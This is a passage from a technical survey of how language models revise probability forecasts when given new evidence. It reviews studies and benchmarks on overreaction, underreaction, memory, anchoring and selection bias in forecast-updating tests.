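*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, by Akke, Yang and colleagues, used noise-corrected statistics and found the opposite of entrenchment. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, searched for the best combination of ingredients and conditions, such as the catalyst, solvent and temperature for a chemical reaction. In each round, a judge model inferred their beliefs from their written reasoning.

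After the correction, the slope was negative and movement exceeded uncertainty reduction at every step. The models' beliefs moved about three times as much after the first results as on average later. This judge rated each round's reasoning separately, so later rounds could not have influenced its ratings.

Akke and colleagues also varied how much the models could use knowledge from training. One version of the task used real chemical names, another used generic labels, and a third disguised the ingredients as unrelated things such as makes of car and kinds of tree. The overreaction was similar in all three. This counts against the idea that the models just started with overconfident opinions about chemistry that the data then corrected, because they could have had no such opinions about the disguised ingredients. Beliefs inferred from the experiments the models chose also overreacted, and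 correlated at 0.76 with the judge's readings.

A difference in what the models were shown may partly explain why these results and those of He and colleagues have opposite signs. In He and colleagues' experiments, the only new text in the prompt was the model's own argument, while in the biochemical task the prompt contained a growing table of results. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models rely too heavily on data already in the prompt. When they removed the table and left the models a statistical tool trained on the same results, the models explored more widely. A forecasting question falls between these two cases, because the model knows a good deal about the subject and also receives news.

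### One headline at a time

The most direct test of forecast updating is EvolveCast, introduced in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025). Yuan and colleagues built it from yes/no questions on Metaculus, using new comments by forecasters as a sign that something might have happened. For each comment, they searched the previous week's news and kept the article most similar to the comment. This produced 1,613 question-article pairs.

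Each model answered every question twice in separate calls. The first prompt gave the date the question opened and no news. The second gave the news item's date and headline. In a variant, the second prompt contained all the news items for that question up to that date. Yuan and colleagues compared the change in the model's answer with the change in the Metaculus community forecast over the same period. They didn't compare it with the outcome, because a forecaster can respond correctly to news that turns out to be misleading.

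The models' forecasts moved in the same direction as the community's (up, down or no change) on only 22% to 35% of the pairs, compared with 33% for random guessing. The models' changes typically differed from the community's by about 15 points, and on average their forecasts were further from the community's after the news than before it. Asking directly whether the news should raise, lower or not change the forecast worked better. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 matched the community's direction 49% of the time when asked this way, compared with 34% when Yuan and colleagues worked out the direction from its two probabilities.

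Yuan and colleagues' measurements don't establish their conclusion that the models' updates were much too small. Jhang notes that EvolveCast never directly compares the sizes of the two updates. Updates that were too large would also produce a gap of 15 points. Several details of the design make the comparison even harder.

- The models answered on a scale from 1 to 10. A community forecast that rises from 60% to 65% has no counterpart on this scale, so a model that sensibly answers 6 both times gets no credit.
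- The human change covers all the news since the question opened, but the model saw only one headline. A smaller update may be the right response to less evidence.
- A formula rescaled the community's probabilities so that they could not exceed 73%, while the models' answers could reach 100%. A rise from 60% to 90% became a rise from 57% to 70%, so a model that matched the crowd exactly would seem to have moved too far.
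- The models' training cutoffs were unknown. Yuan and colleagues argue that anything a model already knew cancels out in the difference between its two answers. But this knowledge also removes the reason to revise, so it can make the updates too small.

The second objection doesn't apply to the variant with all the news, because the model then has something closer to what the forecasters had. The two larger models did worse with it. Agreement on direction fell from 34% to 30% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 35% to 32% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Both predicted a change more often when the community forecast had stayed the same. A Bayesian can't expect to do worse with more relevant information, so the models were probably using it badly. They may have treated each headline as separate evidence for a change, including headlines that repeated old news or cancelled each other out.

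All the models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. The best were trained to imitate DeepSeek R1's reasoning, and they agreed with the community more often than the ordinary models they were based on, so ability made a difference even within this range. The results are weak evidence about the much larger systems that people now use for forecasting.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) provides cleaner evidence of small updates. The researchers used the model's own probabilities to work out how large its update should be. In one example, the text says that the speaker prefers writers who observe society, and the model must judge whether the speaker's favourite author is Shakespeare or Jane Austen. The researchers measured how likely the model finds that statement if the favourite is Austen and how likely if it is Shakespeare.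 Under Bayes' rule, the ratio of these two probabilities is the factor by which the odds should change, and the researchers compared it with the actual change.

On the logarithmic scale, a slope of 1 between the expected and actual changes would mean the updates were the right size. The slopes for ten models from five families ranged from 0.30 to 0.48. At 0.48, a statement that should multiply the odds by 8 multiplies them by only about 2.7, so a probability of 50% rises to 73% instead of 89%. Within most families, larger models had slopes closer to 1. Imran and colleagues don't know why the updates were too small, and errors in the expected updates would also flatten the slope. They tested only models that had up to about 15 billion parameters and had not been trained as assistants.

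### Forecasts of number series

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, found overreaction in a task where the best forecast is known. Each number in a series equals the previous number multiplied by a constant $\rho$, plus a random shock with a standard deviation of 20. When $\rho$ is 0, past numbers are useless and the best forecast is zero, the long-run average. When $\rho$ is 1, the series is a random walk and the best forecast is the latest number. Economists had already run the task with about 207 people, and Gao and colleagues gave it to Qwen3-32B.

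In each round, the model saw the last 40 numbers and forecast the next two. Every number therefore received two forecasts, one made two rounds ahead and one made a round later, and the difference between them is a revision. The researchers fitted the line

$$\text{outcome} - \text{later forecast} = a + b \times \text{revision} .$$

The left side is the forecast error, which is also the last revision in the path, from the final forecast to the outcome. The regression therefore tests whether one revision predicts the next. For a coherent forecaster with correct beliefs about the series, $b$ is zero. A negative $b$ means that the model tended to revise too far and the outcome moved back toward the earlier forecast.

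The slope was negative for all six values of $\rho$, from −0.456 when $\rho$ was 0 to −0.260 when it was 1. When $\rho$ was 0, a forecast that the model had raised by 10 overshot the outcome by about 4.6 more, on average, than one it had left unchanged. People showed the same pattern, overreacting most when the numbers were unrelated.

The slope of −0.456 may have arisen because the model often answered "about zero" when the prompt asked for the expected change from the latest number. A forecaster who always expects the latest number to persist has a slope of $-(1-\rho)/2$, which is −0.5 when $\rho$ is 0. But for a random walk the same formula gives zero, so this doesn't explain the −0.260. Random variation between calls could produce that slope on its own only if its standard deviation were about 15, three quarters the size of the shocks, which is a lot for a model run at temperature zero.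 The model probably expected recent rises and falls to continue.

A similar pattern appeared when Gao and colleagues asked the same model to forecast monthly returns on shares in large American companies from the previous twelve months' returns, without company names or dates. An extra percentage point of return in the latest month raised the forecast by 0.39 percentage points.

Telling the model that it was a rational investor had almost no effect in the number task. A warning that described the bias moved the slope from −0.260 to −0.150 for the random walk but only from −0.456 to −0.438 when $\rho$ was 0. Training the model further on about 30,000 examples with the correct forecasts shrank the slopes to between −0.073 and −0.027, and none was distinguishable from zero on series that the model had not seen in training.

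This improvement may come from more accurate beliefs about how the series behaves as much as from better updating. Someone who believes that $\rho$ is 0.8 when it is 0 can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still revise too much. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) describes experiments with language models on the same kind of series that measure this error directly, by comparing the true $\rho$ with the value implied by the forecasts. In news forecasting, testers have no known equivalent of $\rho$ to check against, and there is no correct forecast to train on before the outcome.

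### How the wording changes an update

Experimenters can more easily control which way a piece of text should move a probability than how far it should move it. Jhang used 240 pairs of an image caption and a statement about the scene. For each pair, people had written one sentence that makes the statement more likely and one that makes it less likely. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but less so if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. The model gave a probability without an added sentence and then, in separate calls, with one.

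The probabilities moved in the expected direction by an average of 16 to 29 points across 15 model set-ups. When Jhang replaced the words "Here is something else you learned" with "Someone said that", the average update shrank by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of the 15 set-ups. For the other two, gpt-oss-120b and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the difference was too small to be reliable.

A smaller update makes sense because hearsay is weaker evidence than a known fact, but hearsay shouldn't normally count as evidence for the opposite. Yet with the hearsay wording, the share of updates in the wrong direction rose from 9.2% to 11.7% for gpt-6.1-sol and from 16.3% to 22.1% for the small model OLMo-2. Jhang concludes that the wording changes the direction of updates as well as their size. Sampling noise may explain part of the increase, since most conditions had only one answer and random variation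 reverses a small update more easily than a large one.

Jhang does not say whether the updates were too large or too small, because the people who wrote the sentences marked only their direction. In a test over time, the finding means the way the software presents an article can change the revision even when the facts stay the same. If Monday's prompt contains a summary in plain statements and Tuesday's contains quotations from officials, the model may give Tuesday's news less weight for that reason alone.

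Real news can also mislead a model for reasons largely unrelated to how much it updates. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) asked four models 150 forecasting questions with and without ten news extracts. With the extracts, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.26 to 0.23 on finance but worsened from 0.24 to 0.27 on entertainment. Each subject had only 25 questions, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

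Their individual cases show how such errors arise. One model correctly said that the S&P 500 would not be above 6,050 on a given date, then changed its answer after reading about record highs. Another switched from No to Yes on whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150%, because headlines called an increase likely. Both changes look like overreaction, although the new answers may have been reasonable at the time. In a third case, news extracts led a model to take the abbreviation MATS for a trucking show instead of an academic programme, so it updated on news about a different event.

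### Why both errors appear

The studies disagree partly because they used different benchmarks. Yuan and colleagues compared models' updates with those of a crowd that had seen more news, Imran and colleagues with the model's own probabilities, and Gao and colleagues with the outcomes of a known random process. A model could revise its forecast less than the crowd did, but still more than the one headline it read justified.

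A model that doesn't distinguish well between weak and strong evidence would overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, as people do. Suppose that any relevant article moves a model from 50% to 65%. That is an overreaction to a minor poll that justifies 53% and an underreaction to an official announcement that justifies 95%. A test made up mostly of routine headlines would then show overreaction, and one made up of major announcements would show underreaction, although the model behaves identically in both.

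Another possible cause is how models weigh the prompt against what they learned in training. When the prompt contains 40 recent numbers or a growing table of results, a model may give it too much weight. A single headline provides much less information, so the model may stay close to its earlier forecast. This would also fit the drift during reasoning, where the model's own argument fills the prompt. This explanation is a guess based on experiments with different models and tasks. To test it, researchers would have to vary the amount and strength of the evidence they give one model on the same questions.

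### What a single update leaves out

A test with one update has only two forecasts, so it can't show how a model handles a series of news items. Suppose a model starts at 50% and correctly moves to 80% when it reads about an announcement. Three more articles then report the same announcement, and the model treats each as new evidence of equal strength. Its forecast rises to 94%, 98.5% and then 99.6%, when it should have stayed near 80%.

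The same test can't distinguish a slow update from one that is never completed. If news justifies a rise from 50% to 70% and the model moves only to 60%, it may reach 70% the next day, stay at 60%, or fall back to 50% once the article is no longer in its prompt. These faults have different remedies but look the same after one step.

Errors can also change as a sequence gets longer. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares models' updates with correct Bayesian updates in each round of repeated games. For beliefs read from the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B, the slope of actual updates on correct ones was about 1 in the early rounds and fell below 1 later. A test of only the first few updates would have missed this decline.

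Designs like EvolveCast also leave the model's first answer out of the second prompt, so the measured revision is the difference between two independent forecasts. Such a test can't detect a model's tendency to stick to a forecast it has already published. Jhang's design omits the earlier answer too.

The choice of test moments creates another gap. Yuan and colleagues looked for times when forecasters were commenting, which tend to be times when something has happened. The absence of news is also evidence, and a model that updates well on headlines may still fail to lower its forecast as a deadline nears without news.

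Jhang's balanced pairs give each statement one supporting and one opposing sentence, but a coherent forecaster's updates on the two don't have to average zero. The martingale property weights each possible piece of news by its probability, while the pairs weight both sides equally. If a forecast stands at 90%, supporting news should usually be common and move it a little, while opposing news should be rare and move it a lot. An experiment that presents one of each would therefore show a large average fall even for a perfect Bayesian. To test the property itself, an experiment needs news that arrives at its natural rate.

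## Replaying past news to agents that forecast repeatedly

A test with one headline produces only one revision. In a replay, which is run after the outcomes are known, software shows a model dated news in order and hides whatever came later, so a tester can collect a whole probability path in hours and score it at once. Three replay environments, Forecast-Dojo, ForecastGym and FutureSim, appeared in 2026. Their results show that news improves models' forecasts and that memory makes the revisions smaller, but are less clear about whether the revisions are rational.

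### How the three environments work

Forecast-Dojo takes its questions from Polymarket and its news from an archive of 18.8 million dated articles. Ye and colleagues tested 12 models on 230 events that opened and closed between March and May 2026, after every model's knowledge cutoff or release. They chose at least three forecast dates for each event, 797 in all, and ran each model four times per date in each of three settings. In one setting, the model had no tools and saw only the question and the date. In another, it could search the archive, read articles and run calculations, but it started over on each date. The third setting added a notebook that the model rewrote on each date and read on the next.

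ForecastGym replays search results that were saved while the questions were open, instead of letting the models search. Every run therefore uses the same evidence on the same dates. Tao and colleagues scored forecasts on 144 questions, at an average of four dates each.

FutureSim gives its agents more freedom. An agent is a language model that works through many steps and chooses its own searches and other actions. Goel and colleagues generated 330 questions from Al Jazeera news reports and gave them all to each agent at once. The agent then moved day by day from 24 December 2025 to 28 March 2026, with a news archive that grew as it went. It decided which questions to research and when to revise, and it could propose up to five answers per question, each with a probability. When a question resolved, the agent learned the answer and its score. Of the three, this setup is the closest to how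 people would use a forecasting agent, but an unchanged forecast may mean only that the agent never looked at the question again.

### Scores improve when news arrives

Ye and colleagues divided each event's forecast dates into early, middle and late thirds. With research tools and no notebook, the average Brier score fell from 0.670 in the early third to 0.606 in the late third, and all 12 models improved. (On this 0-to-2 scale, giving every option the same probability would score 0.771.) Without tools, the score stayed near 0.769 throughout, which means the improvement with tools came from the news and not from the approaching deadline or leaked knowledge of the outcome. The market's score improved much more, from 0.597 to 0.438.

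Scores improved more on steps with more news. Ye and colleagues measured how much news arrived between two dates by counting the entries dated within that interval in the other models' notebooks. The average improvement was 0.007 on the quarter of steps with the fewest entries and 0.071 on the quarter with the most. Models that recorded more new evidence also tended to improve more over an event, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across the 12 models. The number of searches was less strongly correlated with improvement, at 0.31. The notebooks miss any evidence that no model found, and the correlation doesn't prove that recording evidence caused the improvement.

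A fall in the Brier score also indicates how much a forecaster should have moved. For a yes/no question, the improvement from one date to the next is

$$(p_t-Y)^2-(p_{t+1}-Y)^2=(p_{t+1}-p_t)^2+2(p_t-p_{t+1})(p_{t+1}-Y).$$

The last term averages zero for a coherent forecaster with correct beliefs, because on the later date the forecaster already knows $p_t-p_{t+1}$, and the error $p_{t+1}-Y$ averages zero given what it knows then. The average improvement in the score therefore equals the average squared revision. If the average squared revision is larger than the average improvement, the forecasts move too much.

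The same holds for several options if the squared changes are added up. The improvement of 0.064 in Forecast-Dojo would justify an average squared change of 0.064 between an early and a late forecast. The market's improvement of 0.159 would justify two and a half times as much. Without tools, the scores didn't improve, so the forecasts shouldn't have moved at all. Ye and colleagues didn't report the size of the revisions, so their published results don't show whether the models moved more than they should have.

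### Memory makes revisions smaller

Tao and colleagues measured revisions. They ran Gemini 3.8 Flash on saved results from one search tool and changed only what the model carried forward or could reread.

| What the model saw on each date | Mean size of revision | Size relative to the market's | Share in the market's direction | Brier score, all dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest results, earlier forecast with reasons, and notes | 0.045 | 0.76 | 59% | 0.228 |
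| Latest results and earlier forecast with reasons | 0.049 | 0.83 | 59% | 0.232 |
| Latest results only | 0.084 | 1.24 | 50% | 0.237 |
| All results so far | 0.059 | 0.91 | 49% | 0.232 |
| Results of a keyword search over everything so far | 0.075 | 1.10 | 46% | 0.241 |

Without memory, the forecasts jumped by 8.4 points on average and moved in the market's direction no more often than chance. Sampling noise could produce both results. If the noise is normally distributed, two answers to the same prompt differ on average by about 1.13 times its standard deviation, so a standard deviation of 7.4 points would produce 8.4-point jumps without any news. Murphy measured a standard deviation of 10.5 points for Gemini 3 Flash, an older model, although each of those runs did its own searches.

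Lost evidence probably explains part of the jumping too. When the model could reread all earlier results, its average revision fell to 0.059, but its revisions still matched the direction of the market's only half the time. Agreement rose to 59% only when the model saw its previous forecast. This increase is unlikely to be chance, though the standard error is at least 2.4 points because there were at most 432 pairs of successive dates. Adding notes to the previous forecast changed little, which suggests that the model's forecasts became steadier mostly because it saw the previous forecast itself.

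The steadier forecasts were only slightly more accurate. Removing all memory worsened the Brier score by 0.010, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.018. All the models' scores stayed roughly flat as the event approached, while the market's score improved from 0.215 when collection began to 0.176 on the last date.

### Why a ratio of 0.76 doesn't show underreaction

Tao and colleagues interpret the smaller revisions with notes as mild underreaction. But they compared average absolute changes with the market's, rather than comparing movement with uncertainty reduction. A forecaster that changes by 4.5 points every time has an average squared revision of 0.002. One that stays still nine times in ten and otherwise jumps by 45 points has the same average absolute change but an average squared revision of 0.020.

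Market prices seem to behave more like the second forecaster. If the prices are rational, their improvement of 0.039 over about three steps implies an average squared move of 0.013, the same as if every move were 11 points. The ratios in the table imply an average move of only six or seven points, so a few large moves probably made up most of the market's movement.

The market is also a poor benchmark because its traders know more than the models. In the cases where the models trailed it badly, Tao and colleagues attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to missing public information as to misreading. A forecaster that sees less news should normally revise less before the outcome is known, so a ratio of 0.76 could be right, or even too high.

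The formula for score improvements gives a rough check. The average squared revision can't be smaller than the square of the average revision, so without memory it was at least 0.007 per step, or 0.021 over three steps. The Brier score averaged 0.237 over all dates and 0.230 on the last one. If it improved evenly, it fell by about 0.014 in total, less than the movement would require. With notes, the minimum movement was 0.006 and the estimated improvement was 0.020. This is weak evidence of excess volatility without memory, but 144 questions are too few to distinguish 0.014 from 0.021, and the true movement could be well above the minimum in both cases.

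### Steadiness and anchoring

Keeping notes can steady a model's forecasts, but it can also preserve a mistake. In the Norges Bank example, all four models drifted the wrong way as they kept emphasizing soft inflation in their notes, even though the prompt included an instruction not to anchor on the earlier forecast if the evidence now pointed elsewhere. Errors don't always persist. Claude Sonnet 5 mistook undated pages about a 2018 win for news of an upcoming American football game, but the error disappeared on the next date even though the model kept notes.

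Goel and colleagues tested anchoring directly. They replaced every agent's first forecasts with those of the weakest agent, Qwen3.6 Plus, and reran the three months. Their score is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for no forecast and negative for a forecast worse than none. GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved by similar amounts, GLM 5.1 improved less, and Qwen3.6 Plus hardly improved. None reached zero by the end, although the agents saw their negative scores as questions resolved. They had scored above zero when they started from their own forecasts.

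The prompt may have caused part of this anchoring, because it included the rule "Do NOT re-predict questions from scratch unless you find specific new evidence". That rule is sensible for an agent's own forecast, since the same evidence should give the same answer, but not for a forecast inherited from a weaker model, which a rational agent would replace on the first day. The agents also had hundreds of questions to attend to. All five revised their forecasts at least once on only 46 of the 330 questions. Their scores rose quickly on those 46, though Goel and colleagues suggest that there was unusually strong news about them.

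The rule can also create drift when there is no news. If a question asks whether something will happen by a deadline, an agent that skips questions without news leaves its forecast unchanged, then makes one large, predictable cut when it checks the question near the deadline.

In another comparison, GPT 5.5 updated its forecasts day by day, and its top answer was right on 24.8% of 330 questions. When Goel and colleagues asked it each question separately one day before resolution, with the same archive and no earlier forecast, it was right on 31.2%, or about 21 more questions. They call the difference a clear inefficiency in adapting, but the separate prompts also let the model concentrate on one question at a time. The Brier-based score didn't improve significantly, because the model spread its probabilities poorly. Coherence concerns probabilities rather than top answers, so this is only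 weak evidence that anchoring made the probabilities worse.

The clearest sign of predictable drift came when Goel and colleagues stopped adding news to the archive. GPT 5.5 kept revising its forecasts and became more confident, but its accuracy was 17.9% and its score ended below zero. Some forecasts should change as time passes without news, and the agent may have learned something by thinking longer, but neither would justify growing confidence that makes the score worse. The pattern resembles the positive slopes that He, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Martingale Score* when models reasoned without new evidence.

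All three models that Goel and colleagues tested without memory did worse than they did with it. When searches returned weak or old articles, agents with memory often kept a reasonable earlier forecast, while agents without it reasoned from scratch and moved too far towards a plausible story. But some agents with memory treated their own earlier notes as established facts and became overconfident.

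The notebook in Forecast-Dojo had similarly mixed effects, improving the Brier score of six models and worsening that of the other six. GPT-5.6 Sol's score improved from 0.554 to 0.546, but mainly because fewer of its runs ended without a usable forecast. Where it gave a usable forecast both with and without the notebook, the notebook worsened its score by 0.001. The notebook's most reliable benefit was lower cost, which fell by 8% to 33% for the five proprietary models.

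### Written beliefs within one research session

Murphy's Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster also keeps a written record, but only within a single forecast date. After each search, the model rewrites a short summary with a probability, a confidence level, the evidence for and against, and open questions. It can take up to ten steps before it submits an answer. Murphy tested the system with and without the summary on 400 question-and-date pairs, scored by $100(1-\sqrt{\text{Brier}})$, where higher is better. The summary raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 70.2 to 73.2 and Gemini 3 Flash's from 70.3 to 72.3. GPT-5.4's score fell by 0.4 points, which may be chance.

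Probabilities can move very unevenly within a session. One question was whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025. In one run, the model started at 50%, fell to 5% after a sceptical first search, and rose to 65% when it read about the executive order. It stayed there for seven steps, then submitted 28%. The last drop came when the model finally took into account evidence that the site used static maps, with no new search result. The movement was 0.70, while uncertainty fell by 0.05. Many paths like this would show serious excess volatility.

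Murphy calls the procedure "Bayesian-inspired" and notes that it may not meet the consistency conditions for real Bayesian updating. He also tried an explicit version, in which a model rated from 0 to 10 how typical each search result would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not. He then used the logarithm of the ratio of the two ratings to update the log odds. On 80 questions, the best explicit version scored 65.7, against 70.4 when the model wrote down its new probability directly.

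The explicit version worked best when Murphy multiplied each change by 0.35. With the full search history in the prompt, the best multiplier was zero, which means ignoring the search results. He notes that adding up the ratings counts overlapping evidence more than once. The ratings could also exaggerate how informative each result is. Either fault would make a model overreact to a long run of news.

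*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracked the probabilities of two trained agents as they researched 408 questions. Scores generally improved from the first recorded probability to the last, but rising confidence didn't always come with better scores, and one agent's scores hardly changed over the last quarter of its research. A forecaster that becomes more certain without becoming more accurate is gaining more confidence than the evidence justifies. These results and Murphy's concern updates within one research session, and errors in updates between dates may differ.

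### Training on several dates

In *AlphaBet*, Ye and colleagues, some of whom also built Forecast-Dojo, trained the model GLM-4.5-Air by reinforcement learning. The model researched and forecast each of 1,028 resolved events on several dates, and they based the reward for each forecast on its Brier score. On Forecast-Dojo's 230 test events, this training lowered the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626, compared with 0.668 when the model trained on only one date per event.

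Training on several dates helped early forecasts most. Its advantage over training on one date was 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the market closed, but only 0.017 for those made in the last three days. A model with better early forecasts has less left to learn, so its forecasts should change less.

In principle, rewarding accuracy on every date also encourages coherence, because the most accurate forecasts form a martingale as long as the agent's knowledge only grows. No extra reward for steadiness is necessary. But an agent that starts afresh on each date can lose evidence it found earlier.

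AlphaBet scored slightly worse with a notebook, at 0.630, although a notebook should help with this problem. Ye and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because each date earns its own reward, so a note gets no credit for improving a later forecast. They also found that dividing the rewards by their standard deviation, a common training step, made the forecasts too extreme. Such forecasts would tend to move back towards the middle as news arrives.

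### Has anyone run a formal test?

None of these studies reports regressing revisions on earlier forecasts, or comparing movement with uncertainty reduction, across replayed news dates. He, Qiu and colleagues ran the regression on forecasting questions, but they used revisions between reasoning steps rather than between news dates. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* applies both tests, but to agents that planned experiments.

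Forecast-Dojo has much of what a coherence test needs. Its code and data are public, its test events give 567 revisions per run, and its four runs per date provide the repeated answers needed to remove sampling noise. But its choice of dates and events would bias the test.

The dates are a problem because Ye and colleagues favoured days on which the market moved. They split each event's life into equal periods and picked the highest-scoring day in each. The size of the day's price change made up 70% of the score, and the total volume of news made up almost all the rest. Nobody can know which day had the largest price change until the period is over.

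Suppose a coherent model's forecast always equals the market price, which starts at 80%. On the first day, the price rises or falls by 6 points with equal chance. On the second day, it rises by 4 points five times in six and falls by 20 points otherwise, so the average change is zero on both days. A tester who keeps the day with the larger change picks the second day only when the price falls by 20 points. The average forecast is then 76.7% on the chosen days, although it is 80% on either day over all events. The tester would find a predictable fall of 3.3 points, and a movement of 0.010 while uncertainty rose by 0.010, which looks like excess volatility. The average fall reverses after the chosen day, because the price always rises by 4 points on the second day when the tester keeps the first.

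Choosing forecast dates without hindsight, for example by requesting a forecast whenever the market price has just moved by 10 points, could still cause bias because the model isn't given the price. For an event that starts at 10%, large moves are mostly upward. If news reaches the model's archive after the market has reacted to it, the model's next revision will tend to be upward too, even though it handled its evidence correctly.

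The event filters depend on both outcomes and later prices. One filter removed events if the market's average probability for the actual outcome was above about 95%. If the market priced an event at 97% throughout, this filter would drop it if it happened and keep it if it didn't, so a model that correctly forecast 97% for such events would appear to be wrong every time.

Another filter removed events whose daily price changes added up to less than 50 points, unless at least a fifth of that total was net movement towards the actual outcome. Suppose 1,000 events start at 50%, move once to 60% or 40%, and then resolve Yes at exactly those rates. The filter keeps the 600 whose price moved towards the outcome, so every remaining forecast of 60% is followed by a Yes and every one of 40% by a No. Each path has movement of 0.17 and an uncertainty reduction of 0.25, so a perfectly coherent forecaster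 appears to underreact by about a third.

These two filters together removed only 45 of 423 candidates, so they may not matter much. The activity filter before them cut 7,590 candidates to 423. It required regular trading in the option that eventually won, so it excluded events won by an option that few people had traded. Favourites therefore win more often among the remaining events than a coherent forecaster would expect, and their probabilities will seem to drift upward. A later filter cut 378 events to 230, mostly by requiring enough news two days before the market closed. If an event attracts more coverage as it becomes more likely, this filter removes events with little coverage whose forecasts should have fallen.

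The other two environments have smaller versions of the same problem. ForecastGym excluded questions with a starting price below 10% or above 90%. This filter uses no later information, but the model doesn't know the price. If the model first forecasts 5% on a question that passed the filter, the market price was at least 10%, so the model's forecast will probably rise when it finds what the traders knew. In FutureSim, each question comes from an article that reports the answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro often gave some probability to answers such as "no new appointment", which are rarely right for questions written this way.

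Filling in failed forecasts can also add movement. Ye and colleagues replaced each unusable forecast with equal probabilities for all options, which happened on 19% of gpt-oss-120b's runs without a notebook. If a model answers 80% on a yes/no question whenever its run succeeds, but one run in five fails, replacing the failures with 50% adds 0.029 of movement per step, far more than ordinary sampling noise. A test should leave these forecasts out or repeat the run.

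A tester could use Ye and colleagues' archive to avoid most of these biases by fixing the dates in advance and sampling from the 7,590 events available before the trading filter. The tester would have to run new forecasts, because the published ones cover only the chosen dates. GPT-5.5 without a notebook cost $5.85 per forecast, so a test with 3,188 forecasts, as many as the original, would cost about $18,600 for that model.

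## Live benchmarks that keep collecting forecasts

A live benchmark collects forecasts on questions that are still open. The answers can't leak because nobody knows them yet. Nobody can choose the forecast dates by looking at later prices, as happened in Forecast-Dojo. Only some live benchmarks produce probability paths, because most stay up to date by adding new questions and few return to a question that a model has already answered.

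### New questions or new forecasts

If a model's Brier score is 0.15 on a benchmark's March questions and 0.13 on its April questions, the model may have improved, or the April questions may have been easier. Neither score measures revisions to its forecasts, because the model never forecast the same event twice. A single forecast and its outcome form a two-point path, but on such paths the drift test checks only calibration.

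Published scores can change even when nobody makes a new forecast. ForecastBench compares models with 39 superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, who answered its questions once, in July 2024. In *The Copier Line*, an analysis of the benchmark's public files, Dominus (2026) found that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026. Higher scores are better, and a constant 50% forecast scores about 50. The index's scale depends on the average difficulty of all the questions, which had risen, so a chart of the index over time would look like a decline in skill.

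### Benchmarks that score one forecast per question

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark's software adds questions and outcomes every night. Each round has 500 questions, half from prediction markets and forecasting sites and half generated by software from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. A model gives one forecast for each market question and up to eight for each data question. It makes these forecasts on the same day, but each concerns a different date, such as whether a share price will be higher in a week or in a year, so they are forecasts of separate events rather than successive forecasts of one event.

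The prompts for market questions include the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due. The institute also ran its own baseline models without the price. Dominus reports a median index of 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it, while a forecaster who submitted the price itself would have scored 70.93. Of 527 entries with enough resolved market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did reliably better after a correction for the number of comparisons. In a separate analysis of 25 rounds, *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) also found that the best models added almost nothing to the price.

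In 77 of 531 sets of forecasts, the correlation with the market price exceeded 0.95, and one anonymous entry was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of questions. This doesn't prove copying, because about half the questions had prices within five points of 0 or 100%, where independent forecasters would often agree. Outside entrants don't publish their prompts, so nobody can tell whether they used the old price, looked up a newer one or ignored both.

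Language models have nearly caught up with the superforecasters. On the leaderboard of 20 April 2026, which Murphy reproduces, the superforecasters led the best system, from the company Cassi AI, by 70.9 to 67.9 on all questions. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from them. On 11 August, Cassi AI led the superforecasters on market questions by 76.6 to 75.6. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the models are being compared with a human score from 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

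FutureX, a live benchmark for agents, and Daily Oracle, which draws its questions from daily news, also produce no forecast paths. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) lists FutureX as having neither probability forecasts nor forecasts at several times before the outcome. Both benchmarks measure the share of correct answers. Models' accuracy on Daily Oracle fell over time even when they could retrieve news, but the questions differed from month to month.

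*FutureEval* (2026) describes a benchmark run by the forecasting site Metaculus. It includes a leaderboard of models that answer most open questions with a fixed prompt, tournaments in which developers enter their own bots, and human baselines from the site's community and from professional forecasters. The fixed prompt for yes/no questions contains the background, the resolution rules, a news summary and the date. It has no place for a market price, though the news summary could mention one. It also includes the statement that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, which might make a model's revisions too small if a tester reused the prompt on several dates.

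Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* cover 173 bots and 297 questions from early 2026. The main analysis scores each forecast at one moment, so a bot gains nothing by updating afterwards. Ten professional forecasters also answered 99 of the questions, and their forecasts were hidden from the bots. A team of the best bots scored 1.25 points below the professionals on these questions, with a 95% interval from 4.87 below to 2.37 above. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The different questions could explain part of the improvement, but the gap was between 9 and 20 points in all four earlier tournaments listed in *AI forecasting in 2026*. Nine of the ten professionals still scored higher than every bot.

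Metaculus links to its code and data. Its results suggest that the choice of search tool matters less than it did in ForecastGym. Eleven of its bots used DeepSeek-R1 with different search set-ups, and their scores differed by no more than noise would explain.

### Prophet Arena's repeated forecasts

Yang and colleagues built Prophet Arena to collect several forecasts for each event. Every day, their software adds 20 open events from Kalshi. After the first forecast, it schedules each later one halfway between the previous forecast and the event's closing time. An event that closes in 16 days would receive forecasts 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 days before closing, and so on until the gap between forecasts reaches a set minimum.

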